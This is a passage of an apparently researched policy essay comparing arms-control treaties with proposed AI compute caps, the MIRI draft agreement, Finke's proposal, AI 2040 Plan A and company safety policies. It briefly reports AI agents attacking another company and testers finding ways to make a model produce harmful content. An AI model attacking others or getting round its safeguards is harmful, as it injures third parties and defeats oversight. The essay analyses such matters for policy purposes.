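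The treaty then continued for years without Russia, its most important member. NATO members stopped applying it towards Russia only in 2011, and they continued to apply it towards everyone else. Russia attended meetings of the treaty's consultative body until March 2015. This preserved some openness among the remaining states but did not limit Russia's army, the one that worried most of them.

When Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal in June 2023, it cited NATO's enlargement, the failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and arms transfers, presumably to Ukraine. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, emphasised Finland's entry into NATO. On 7 November, the day the withdrawal took effect, NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty, but they had no common timetable. Poland suspended it at once, the United States after 30 days, and Germany after 150, in April 2024. These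 differences hardly mattered for tanks, whose numbers change slowly, but under a compute cap one ally could finish a training run while another was still bound by the cap during its notice period.

Graef attributes the collapse to a political failure to agree on Russia's place in the European order, which the treaty had assumed Russia would accept. On this view, prompt ratification would have changed little. It probably could not have prevented the invasion of Ukraine, but it would have removed one of Russia's stated reasons for suspending the treaty in 2007, seven years before Russia annexed Crimea. We cannot know whether Putin would then have found another reason.

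### New START loses its checks before its numbers

New START was a simpler treaty between two states. From February 2018, each could deploy up to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and own up to 800 launchers and bombers in all. The limit of 800 included launchers not in use, so that neither side could quickly return a large reserve to service.

Satellite images can show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads are inside a missile. New START therefore relied on a sequence of checks, described in the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). Twice a year, each side declared its totals and the number of warheads at every missile and submarine base. When inspectors arrived at a base, the host declared the number on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile and checked its warhead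 count. They could do this up to ten times a year.

Ten inspections a year were good at deterring large-scale cheating in an arsenal of several hundred missiles, but poor at finding a handful of extra warheads. If a government had overloaded one missile in ten and declared them all normal, and inspectors in effect chose missiles at random, they would have had a 65 per cent chance of exposing at least one false declaration within a year and an 88 per cent chance within two. If the government had overloaded only one missile in fifty, the chance within a year would have been 18 per cent.

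New START inspections stopped in 2020, although neither side had cheated. The United States and Russia had agreed to pause them because of COVID-19, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* notes. In 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, which was less conspicuous than expelling inspectors would have been. An AI agreement could guard against this by giving every pause in inspections an end date, after which a refusal counts as a breach.

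On 21 February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, and on 28 February it notified the United States and stopped sending data. Putin said that Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms-control talks. He later clarified that Russia would keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data update as of 1 March. It then proposed an emergency meeting of the treaty's commission, which Russia rejected, and from 1 June it also withheld its notifications.

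The State Department could soon no longer confirm that Russia was complying with the warhead limit. It had high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but thought that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, one below the maximum, so a single submarine returning from maintenance could have put it over the limit. The department did not conclude that this threatened American security. It acknowledged that data and inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty.

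So the numbers roughly held for three years after verification ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* suggests that this was partly because both countries had planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that the limits would last. Adding warheads also takes money, crews and time in port. A laboratory with idle chips could start a larger training run without building new hardware, so neither the laboratory nor a government worried about it would have the reassurance that such obstacles provide.

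### Expiry, and what each side has done since

New START lasted ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. Presidents Biden and Putin extended it by the full five years in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire. After that, the limits would end on 5 February 2026 unless the parties reached a new agreement.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for one more year, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump said in October that this sounded "like a good idea". In an interview published in January, quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he said that if the treaty expired, "it expires", and promised a better one. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington never formally answered the offer. Negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month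 understanding. A Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

The United States objected mainly to what New START left out. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020 to a little over 600 warheads and will reach 1,000 by 2030. DiNanno also complained that the treaty did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which far outnumber those of the United States.

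A clause like Article 21 of the London naval treaty would have met the first complaint by letting the United States respond to China's build-up while the data exchanges continued. It would not have met the second, because a right to exceed existing limits doesn't control weapons that the treaty never limited. New START did let the parties discuss new kinds of weapon in its commission, but by 2023 the commission had stopped meeting.

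Since the expiry, neither government has firmly committed to the old limits. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect them only as long as the United States did. Six days later, the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026) quoted Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, as saying of an informal deal, "I know of no such agreement." Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. If that is right, the Navy has begun to reverse a step it took to comply with the limits, when it disabled four launch tubes on each submarine.

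In July 2025, before the treaty ended, Congress provided $62 million to reopen those tubes after 1 March 2026, less than four weeks after the expiry date. Finke warns that a fixed end date would likewise let AI developers who expected no renewal use the last months of an agreement to prepare for a rapid start.

New START left both sides with an overhang, the capacity to expand quickly, and an AI limit could do the same. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers and could load the hundreds stored at bomber bases within days or weeks. The treaty had counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. American submarines could realistically take 400 to 500 more warheads over many months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both sides loaded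 everything they could, each arsenal might nearly double, though the federation thinks this highly unlikely. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told a Senate committee that Russia could quickly pull ahead in a race to load more warheads.

No replacement was close by the end of November 2026. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, a Vietnamese news report, says NBC reported in August that a new Pentagon strategy would put more weight on short-range nuclear weapons. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen for the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms since the expiry. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but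 announced no limits (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). China still wants the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 warheads each, to make deep cuts first.

### Iran and the one-year standard

Iran's nuclear deal of July 2015 came closest to limiting how quickly a party could reach a capability. Iran accepted closer inspection and limits on uranium enrichment, and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to sanctions relief. American negotiators judged the limits by breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the months or more needed to build the bomb itself. They estimated that breakout time was two to three months before the deal, and they wanted it to be at least a year for the deal's first ten years. A year would give inspectors time to notice a breakout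 and other governments time to respond.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to around 90 per cent for a weapon. Most of the work comes at the start, because that is when the machines discard the most unwanted material. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. The approximate figures below use the standard formula for enrichment work and assume each machine does 0.9 units a year. They ignore the time needed to rearrange the machines.

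| Starting material | Work for one bomb's worth | Time with 5,060 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,400 units | 14 months |
| Uranium at 3.67 per cent | 1,500 units | 4 months |
| Uranium at 60 per cent | 60 units | 5 days |

The deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and the stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium compound, about a quarter of what one bomb would need. Iran would have had to make up the rest from natural uranium. On these assumptions, producing enough material for one bomb would have taken just under 12 months, close to the negotiators' target. Before the deal, Iran had tonnes of low-enriched uranium and about twice as many machines running, so it would have needed roughly two months. The one-year margin depended on the limits working together. If Iran had kept to the cap on machines but stockpiled freely, the margin would have fallen to about four months.

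A compute cap could use the same method. The parties would first decide how long they need to detect and answer a breakout, then set the cap, the permitted number of chips and the stock of unused chips together. The calculation would be much less reliable, however, because the physics of enrichment is well understood, while nobody has a comparable formula for how much computation a dangerous AI system needs.

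### The United States stops first, and Iran follows in steps

On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Iran nuclear deal and reimpose its sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire too soon and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. The deal was a political commitment and not a treaty, and it did not require a party to give notice before leaving.

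Iran stayed within the limits for another year while it asked the European governments to replace the trade it had lost. It then abandoned the limits one at a time. In July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile limit and, a few days later, the 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment. By January 2020 it had also abandoned the limits on centrifuge research, on the number of centrifuges, and on enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. The deal recorded Iran's position that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", and Iran presented each step as a lawful and reversible response.

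The gradual approach left room for bargaining. Iran could have shipped its extra uranium abroad or diluted it, as it had in 2015, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned from running better centrifuges. During talks on restoring the deal in early 2022, American officials reportedly concluded that the old limits would now give a breakout time well short of a year. A compute cap restored after a few years of better algorithms would likewise be less effective than it was originally.

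In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days, and in July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put it at one or two weeks. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Just before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

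Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time confidently, because that depends on the stockpile and the working centrifuges, and inspectors have seen neither at the bombed sites since the strikes began in June 2025. The agency does not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is, because its inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also asked for assurances that information on its programme would not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", after the United States had offered up to $20 million for such information. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security in Iraq,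 but Iran has already been attacked.

### How the UN sanctions returned

The deal's negotiators expected that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China would then veto any new sanctions. They therefore reversed the effect of the veto, in a procedure usually called snapback. The Security Council wrote it into Resolution 2231 in 2015:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Council that another party is in significant breach.
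2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that *continues* the relief from sanctions.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old UN sanctions apply again automatically. Any permanent member can ensure this by vetoing the resolution.

The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. It argued that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Nearly all the other Council members rejected the claim, and the Council took no action. A party that leaves an agreement may therefore lose the ability to use the agreement's penalties.

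Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The parties did not reach such an agreement. On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

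Another clause strongly influenced the timing. The European governments' power to restore the sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025, which forced a decision about two months after a war, when Iran had the least reason to admit inspectors. The penalty was also all or nothing, so the Europeans had no proportionate UN response as Iran broke the limits in small steps from 2019. This helps to explain why they held back for six years.

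Snapback worked as designed legally, since Russia and China could not stop it. But they refused to recognise the result, and the committee that supervises UN sanctions needs its members to cooperate. By September 2026 the committee was paralysed, according to Kossaify (2026) in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. That month the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Murphy (2026) in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new measure. Iran's UN mission cited the referral as proof that snapback had failed, according to *Iran slams Western UN referral push as ‘desperate action’* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Iran has an interest in that conclusion, and American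 and European sanctions still hurt its economy, but the UN measures have not brought the inspectors back.

### What could not change, and what failed first

| Agreement | What the parties could not adjust | What failed, in order |
|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | The two groups of states | Ratification of the revision; Russia's data and inspections (2007); Russian membership (2023) |
| New START | Its two-party membership, the weapons it covered and its final date | Inspections (2020); data (2023); the limits (2026) |
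| Iran deal | The exchange of limits for sanctions relief, after a new US government rejected it | American sanctions relief (2018); Iran's limits (from 2019); extra inspections (2021); access to the bombed sites (2025) |

Inspections can outlast the limits they verify, as they did in Iran. Inspectors accurately reported the growing stockpile for years, but the other governments could not agree on a remedy. With New START, the United States lost the ability to verify Russia's warhead count, though the total probably stayed near the limit. Accurate information made a difference only when someone had a usable response to it. Restraint sometimes continued without that information because expansion was slow and expensive.

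Disputes over issues outside the agreements were a major cause of these failures. NATO members withheld ratification of the adapted CFE Treaty as leverage in disputes with Russia over Georgia and Moldova, and Russia withheld inspections under New START as leverage in the dispute over Ukraine. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov has rejected "compartmentalization", which means negotiating on nuclear arms separately from other disputes. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

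A government can do this with any step that needs its fresh consent, such as ratification, renewal or permission for inspectors to enter. Snapback was harder to exploit because it took effect unless the Council acted to stop it. The same default could apply to the useful parts of an AI limit, so that inspections resume and the cap continues unless the parties jointly decide otherwise. A determined government could still refuse to comply, but it would have to do so openly instead of just withholding its consent.

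## What do current AI proposals and company policies say about change and exit?

The fullest public draft of an AI treaty keeps its limits in force until the leading powers jointly decide to loosen them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They developed it from the treaty that accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI is an American non-profit that thinks building superintelligence with present methods would probably lead to catastrophe. Finke and the AI Futures Project propose very different ways to handle change. Some AI companies have also written exceptions into their safety policies in case a competitor is less careful.

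### The MIRI draft gives two governments a veto

The draft sets its rules by the size of a training run.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data first, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

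The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, so the ban would cover runs as large as some that developers had already carried out by 2025. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so someone training secretly on a cluster that size would need about two years to reach the banned level.

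Scher and colleagues also try to stop the cap from weakening as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of seven. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and it allows runs in the monitored band to use only techniques on an approved list.

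An Executive Council governs the agreement. The United States and China are its first members, and it may admit others. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that coordinates monitoring. Other countries can join the agreement, and the Council may invite them to its debates, but they cannot vote.

The head of the agency can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If researchers discovered a training method that made runs of 10²³ FLOP dangerous, the agency could cut the cap tenfold that day, but the cap would go back up a month later if either government remained unconvinced. The snapback procedure in the Iran deal had a safer default, since sanctions returned unless the UN Security Council acted to stop them.

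The article does not limit this emergency power to lowering a threshold. In principle, the agency could use it to raise the cap for thirty days when a non-party starts a build-up, which would make it a very short escalator clause. Scher and colleagues almost certainly don't intend this, because they consider it a strength that short-term pressure cannot relax the limits without the Council's consensus.

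Article XI of the draft deals with disputes. A party accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes.

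Under the draft's deadlines, a suspicion could lead to an inspection in about a week. But a challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, and a finding of violation appears to need it too, so the United States and China could each block an investigation of itself. The procedure might work against a smaller member with a hidden data centre, but it would do little in a dispute between these two founders, the kind most likely to end the agreement. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services, whose independent checks the draft explicitly protects. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade a worried government to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can force it to.

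Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it. The other members can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the article does not require them to ratify amendments. This would avoid the problem with the adapted CFE Treaty, which never took effect because it did not get the ratifications it needed. It would also let two governments change every other member's obligations, and a member that objected could only leave.

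### Leaving the MIRI agreement means giving up the chips

Article XV keeps the book treaty's supreme-interests clause and its 12 months' notice. Unlike the NPT, it does not require the departing state to say which events have jeopardized its interests. During the notice period, the state must transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Council approves, or permanently disable them under supervision. This requirement goes beyond anything Scher and colleagues readily found in earlier treaties. After the state leaves, the remaining parties may still take Protective Actions against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

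Under these rules, a signatory that saw a non-party building a huge data centre would gain nothing by leaving, because it would lose its own chips. Signatories would instead be expected to stop the non-party, first with export controls and sanctions and, as a last resort, with force. That is reasonable if superintelligence would be a catastrophe whoever built it, since a second builder would add to the danger. But it is a poor answer for a government that mainly fears a rival with a powerful AI system that works as the rival intends. Such a government would want to match the rival, and the draft gives it no lawful way to do so.

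The exit duties would also be hardest to enforce against the states that matter most. A small country might surrender its chips under pressure, but nobody could force the United States or China to do so without risking a war. A government that wanted to build advanced AI would be very unlikely to disable its own hardware first. It would more likely suspend the agreement or break it, as North Korea did when it expelled inspectors before giving notice. A very strict exit clause may therefore deprive the other parties of the warning it was meant to give them.

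Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They mention stronger deterrents, such as switches that would let each side disable the other's chips, but do not include them in the draft. They also expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

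MIRI does not expect governments to accept all of this at once. Its *Summary* (2026) starts with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The next steps are secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs. Binding limits follow only after the two countries have tested ways to verify them. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would belong to the early stages.

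### Finke asks when the cap should rise

Scher and colleagues discuss the end of the limits only in general terms. They mention, among other possibilities, a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. Finke looks at this question much more closely and judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria, in descending order of importance:

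- *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to obstruct it.
- *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom the condition leaves a government that changes its mind.
- *Verifiability* is how clearly the parties can tell that they have met the condition, using evidence they all trust.
- *Precedent* is the condition's record in earlier agreements.

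This order depends on Finke's assumption that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. Less fearful governments would care more about the last three criteria.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
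| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are Finke's own judgments, and some are debatable. For example, Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the discussion but medium in the table. Even if two governments agreed on every grade, they could still want different treaties because they ordered the criteria differently. As a rough calculation, if each high grade gets three points, each medium two and each low one, and the criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points and a fixed time limit gets 19. If the governments distrust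 each other more than they fear AI, they might put verifiability first, followed by sovereignty, precedent and accuracy. The time limit then wins by 25 points to 19.

Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI, is hard to measure with a test that everyone trusts. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none found a method that worked in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such methods within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have raised the cap too early.

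A condition based on the absence of incidents has the opposite problem, because anyone who wanted to keep the cap in place could cause an incident. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If the treaty required a year with no incidents, the cap might never rise. Even a year without incidents would be weak evidence about the behavior of much more capable systems, so the medium grade for accuracy seems too high.

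A global development project could also give individual countries leverage. If the cap could not rise until a particular country joined, that country could keep everyone under the cap by staying out.

Another 2025 proposal, by Scholefield and colleagues, is a "conditional" treaty. Developers could train above a compute threshold subject to audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could halt the work if the risk proved unacceptable. The parties would not need to agree on when a general ban should end, but the institutes would have to recognise the danger in time.

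### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement. These conditions would address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A variation would let a chosen group of signatories approve the conditions, in case unanimity proved too difficult.

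Finke's proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members were not yet sure enough to commit to specific measures and agreed to do research first. AI develops too quickly to wait for research, so Finke would impose the cap from the first day and leave only the conditions for lifting it to be decided later.

The fixed term makes the agreement easier to join but also easier to end. A government that lost interest could end it just by withholding its consent until the five years were over. New START ended in much the same way, after Washington gave no formal answer to Russia's offer of another year. The MIRI draft protects against this by continuing indefinitely, but then a government with a good reason to raise the cap can't do so if its rival benefits from keeping it low.

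Finke would let a party withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. That period was chosen to match the fastest data-centre buildout so far, so a party that gave notice on the day a non-party started building would no longer be bound at about the time the non-party was ready to train.

That leaves no time for the signatory to discover the construction, work out its purpose and decide to leave. If these steps took two months, the outsider could begin training two months before the signatory was free. If construction took 12 months, the signatory would have six months to spare. Finke acknowledges that construction might become faster. A treaty number taken from 2026 data-centre schedules could be out of date well before the five years are up.

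The notice periods in the two proposals serve different purposes. Finke's four months is roughly how long a threatened state can safely wait before it responds. The 12 months in the MIRI draft gives the other parties time to remove the departing state's ability to respond at all. A compromise of eight months might serve neither purpose.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no non-party had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke argues that the clause exists mainly to protect signatories from such an outsider, that withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty were controversial, and that the Washington naval treaty was relatively successful. The Washington treaty is a strange example, because it did have an exit clause and Japan used it. Its distinctive feature was that no party's withdrawal could take effect before the end of 1936. It therefore supports a minimum term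 during which nobody can leave, but not a treaty with no exit.

Even if every country capable of building frontier AI signed, some might still want to leave for other reasons, such as suspected cheating, war or a change of government. Finke argues elsewhere that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. By that reasoning, a way to exit would still be useful. The case for omitting the exit clause is stronger for a five-year agreement than for a permanent one, because a dissatisfied government would know when its obligations would end.

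### Plan A expects the deal to fail eventually

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the slowdown plan that Axios reported on 9 July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario from the AI Futures Project, which earlier wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI development. The group calls the new scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the aim was regular progress every year without an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

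In the deal described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses new training runs during a long negotiation. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes the next steps. The two governments trace existing chips through customer records and other evidence, and take joint control of the supply of new ones. They move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. By the scenario's estimate, this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

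Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise by the same amount at the same time. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those systems to work on alignment. They allow more powerful systems only around 2040, once they are confident that alignment is solved.

The rising ceiling reflects how long the authors think such a deal could last. Alexander cites New START and the Iran nuclear deal as evidence that a very slow schedule would outlive the agreement. The chips that escaped the search might also support a dangerous secret project after more than a decade, and better algorithms would eventually let small, easily hidden computers do the same. The plan is therefore to go as fast as safety allows and finish within a decade or two. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*,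 by one of the scenario's authors, also recommends advance measures that would make computing power easier to control if the deal breaks down.

Planning for a breakdown is sensible, but the historical case for expecting one is weaker than Alexander's examples suggest. The NPT has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. A schedule also creates pressure. If both governments believe the deal will soon collapse, each has a reason to raise the ceiling before the safety work is ready and to prepare for the race it expects afterwards.

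### Who decides when the governments disagree?

Plan A relies on research transparency to show where the ceiling should be. The two countries let each other see all their AI research, and the scenario calls for the public to see the ideas as well. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as the main way the parties decide on regulation. Once everyone can see a new technique, experts in every country can argue about its dangers before a company uses it.

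In one example from the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new skills while people are using it. Chinese regulators think this is acceptable, but American regulators want a ban because a system could change after developers have tested its safety and released it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they threaten each other and bargain until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

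*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, takes this passage as evidence that Plan A leaves out the most important part of an agreement. Treaties normally narrow what governments have to bargain over. For example, the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to produce results that differ from what raw power would dictate. Plan A has detailed rules for detecting activity and, as a last resort, lets each side destroy the other's computing capacity, though it would lose its own as well. It has no agreed procedure between the telephone call and that last resort. The critic doubts that this is an oversight, because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

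Plan A's side replies that it debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design if someone proposed one. It argues that transparency with case-by-case bargaining would still be a significant improvement on the present situation. The critic answers that the lack of structure could prevent the deal, because a government would be accepting a definite new danger to its economy in return for protection against a diffuse one. The critic adds that nuclear deterrence at least has a clear alarm, since radar can detect a missile launch, while the alarm for AI would depend on a consensus among experts who are known for disagreeing.

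The critic is right that a government would want to know the procedure for handling disagreements before it signed. But even without a tie-breaker, a treaty can specify what happens while the parties disagree. Under the MIRI draft, a monitored training run could not use continual learning until the technique was on the approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse the run. The technique would stay out of such runs even if Xi and the president disagreed for a year. That default would frustrate the more eager side, which might eventually leave the treaty, but it would stop each new disagreement from becoming an emergency.

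Transparency can also help a non-party that is trying to catch up. The 2031 example describes news of the breakthrough as "a huge gift" to covert projects, and it would also be one to an outsider working in the open. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict the publication of advances instead, as governments have restricted sensitive radar and nuclear research. Another objected that if only Washington and Beijing knew of a very efficient method, each could secretly use it. Kokotajlo's side was open to stricter controls but worried that they would make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

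The critic also questions whether China would want the deal. In the scenario, China signs partly because it is losing the race. If it caught up, or did not believe that a lead of several months could be decisive, it would lose much of that motive. Plan A's side accepts this but replies that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind usually does. The same reasoning applies after the deal is signed. If China overtook the United States under the agreement, China would have less interest in equal ceilings and the United States would have more. Plan A has no provision for renegotiating terms that one side no longer needs.

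### What companies allow themselves when a rival is less careful

Companies have faced a smaller version of this problem in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links the safeguards for a model to its level of dangerous capability. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI reduce its requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

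This is fairly close to Article 25 of the Second London naval treaty. Both provisions let a party respond to an outsider's actions and decide for itself how far it needs to go. Article 25 required three months' notice and consultation with the other parties, while OpenAI only has to announce its decision. OpenAI set itself a higher standard of proof than the naval powers applied in 1938, when Britain and the United States acted on reports about Japanese battleships that they could not confirm, but no outside body can reject OpenAI's assessment.

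The requirement to remain more protective than the rival is the best part of the clause. Suppose two companies have the same exception, and one lowers its safeguards to just above those of a careless third company. The second cannot use this as an excuse to go lower still, because the first remains more careful than the third, whose safeguards remain the floor. Without the requirement, each could cite the other's latest reduction, and both could keep lowering their safeguards. Article 26 of the naval treaty prevented a similar spiral by stopping parties from citing each other's lawful construction.

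Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a comparable exception. If a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, loosened the commitment further. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

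This trigger is much easier to satisfy than OpenAI's, because a rival only has to be close behind and doesn't have to do anything reckless. At most one company can have a significant lead, and in a tight race none does. If three developers were within two months of each other and all had this policy, none would have to pause, even if each thought its next model was dangerous. A treaty escalator with the same trigger would release the United States and China from their limits whenever they were roughly level, which is when each would have most reason to worry about the other.

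A company may do more than its policy requires, as Anthropic did with its six-week training delay in November 2026. It may also change the policy. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so the April 2025 exception may not last. Neither company needs a competitor's consent to change its policy, and a competitor that had relied on the old rules would have no right to be notified.

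## What can be verified, and would verification continue in a crisis?

An AI company can relax its own safeguards without asking anyone, but a state that accepts a limit will want evidence that its rivals are keeping to it. For a compute cap, that evidence has to answer four questions:

1. How many AI chips does each party declare, and where are they?
2. Is the declaration complete?
3. What are the declared chips computing?
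4. Does anyone have a data centre that the declaration leaves out?

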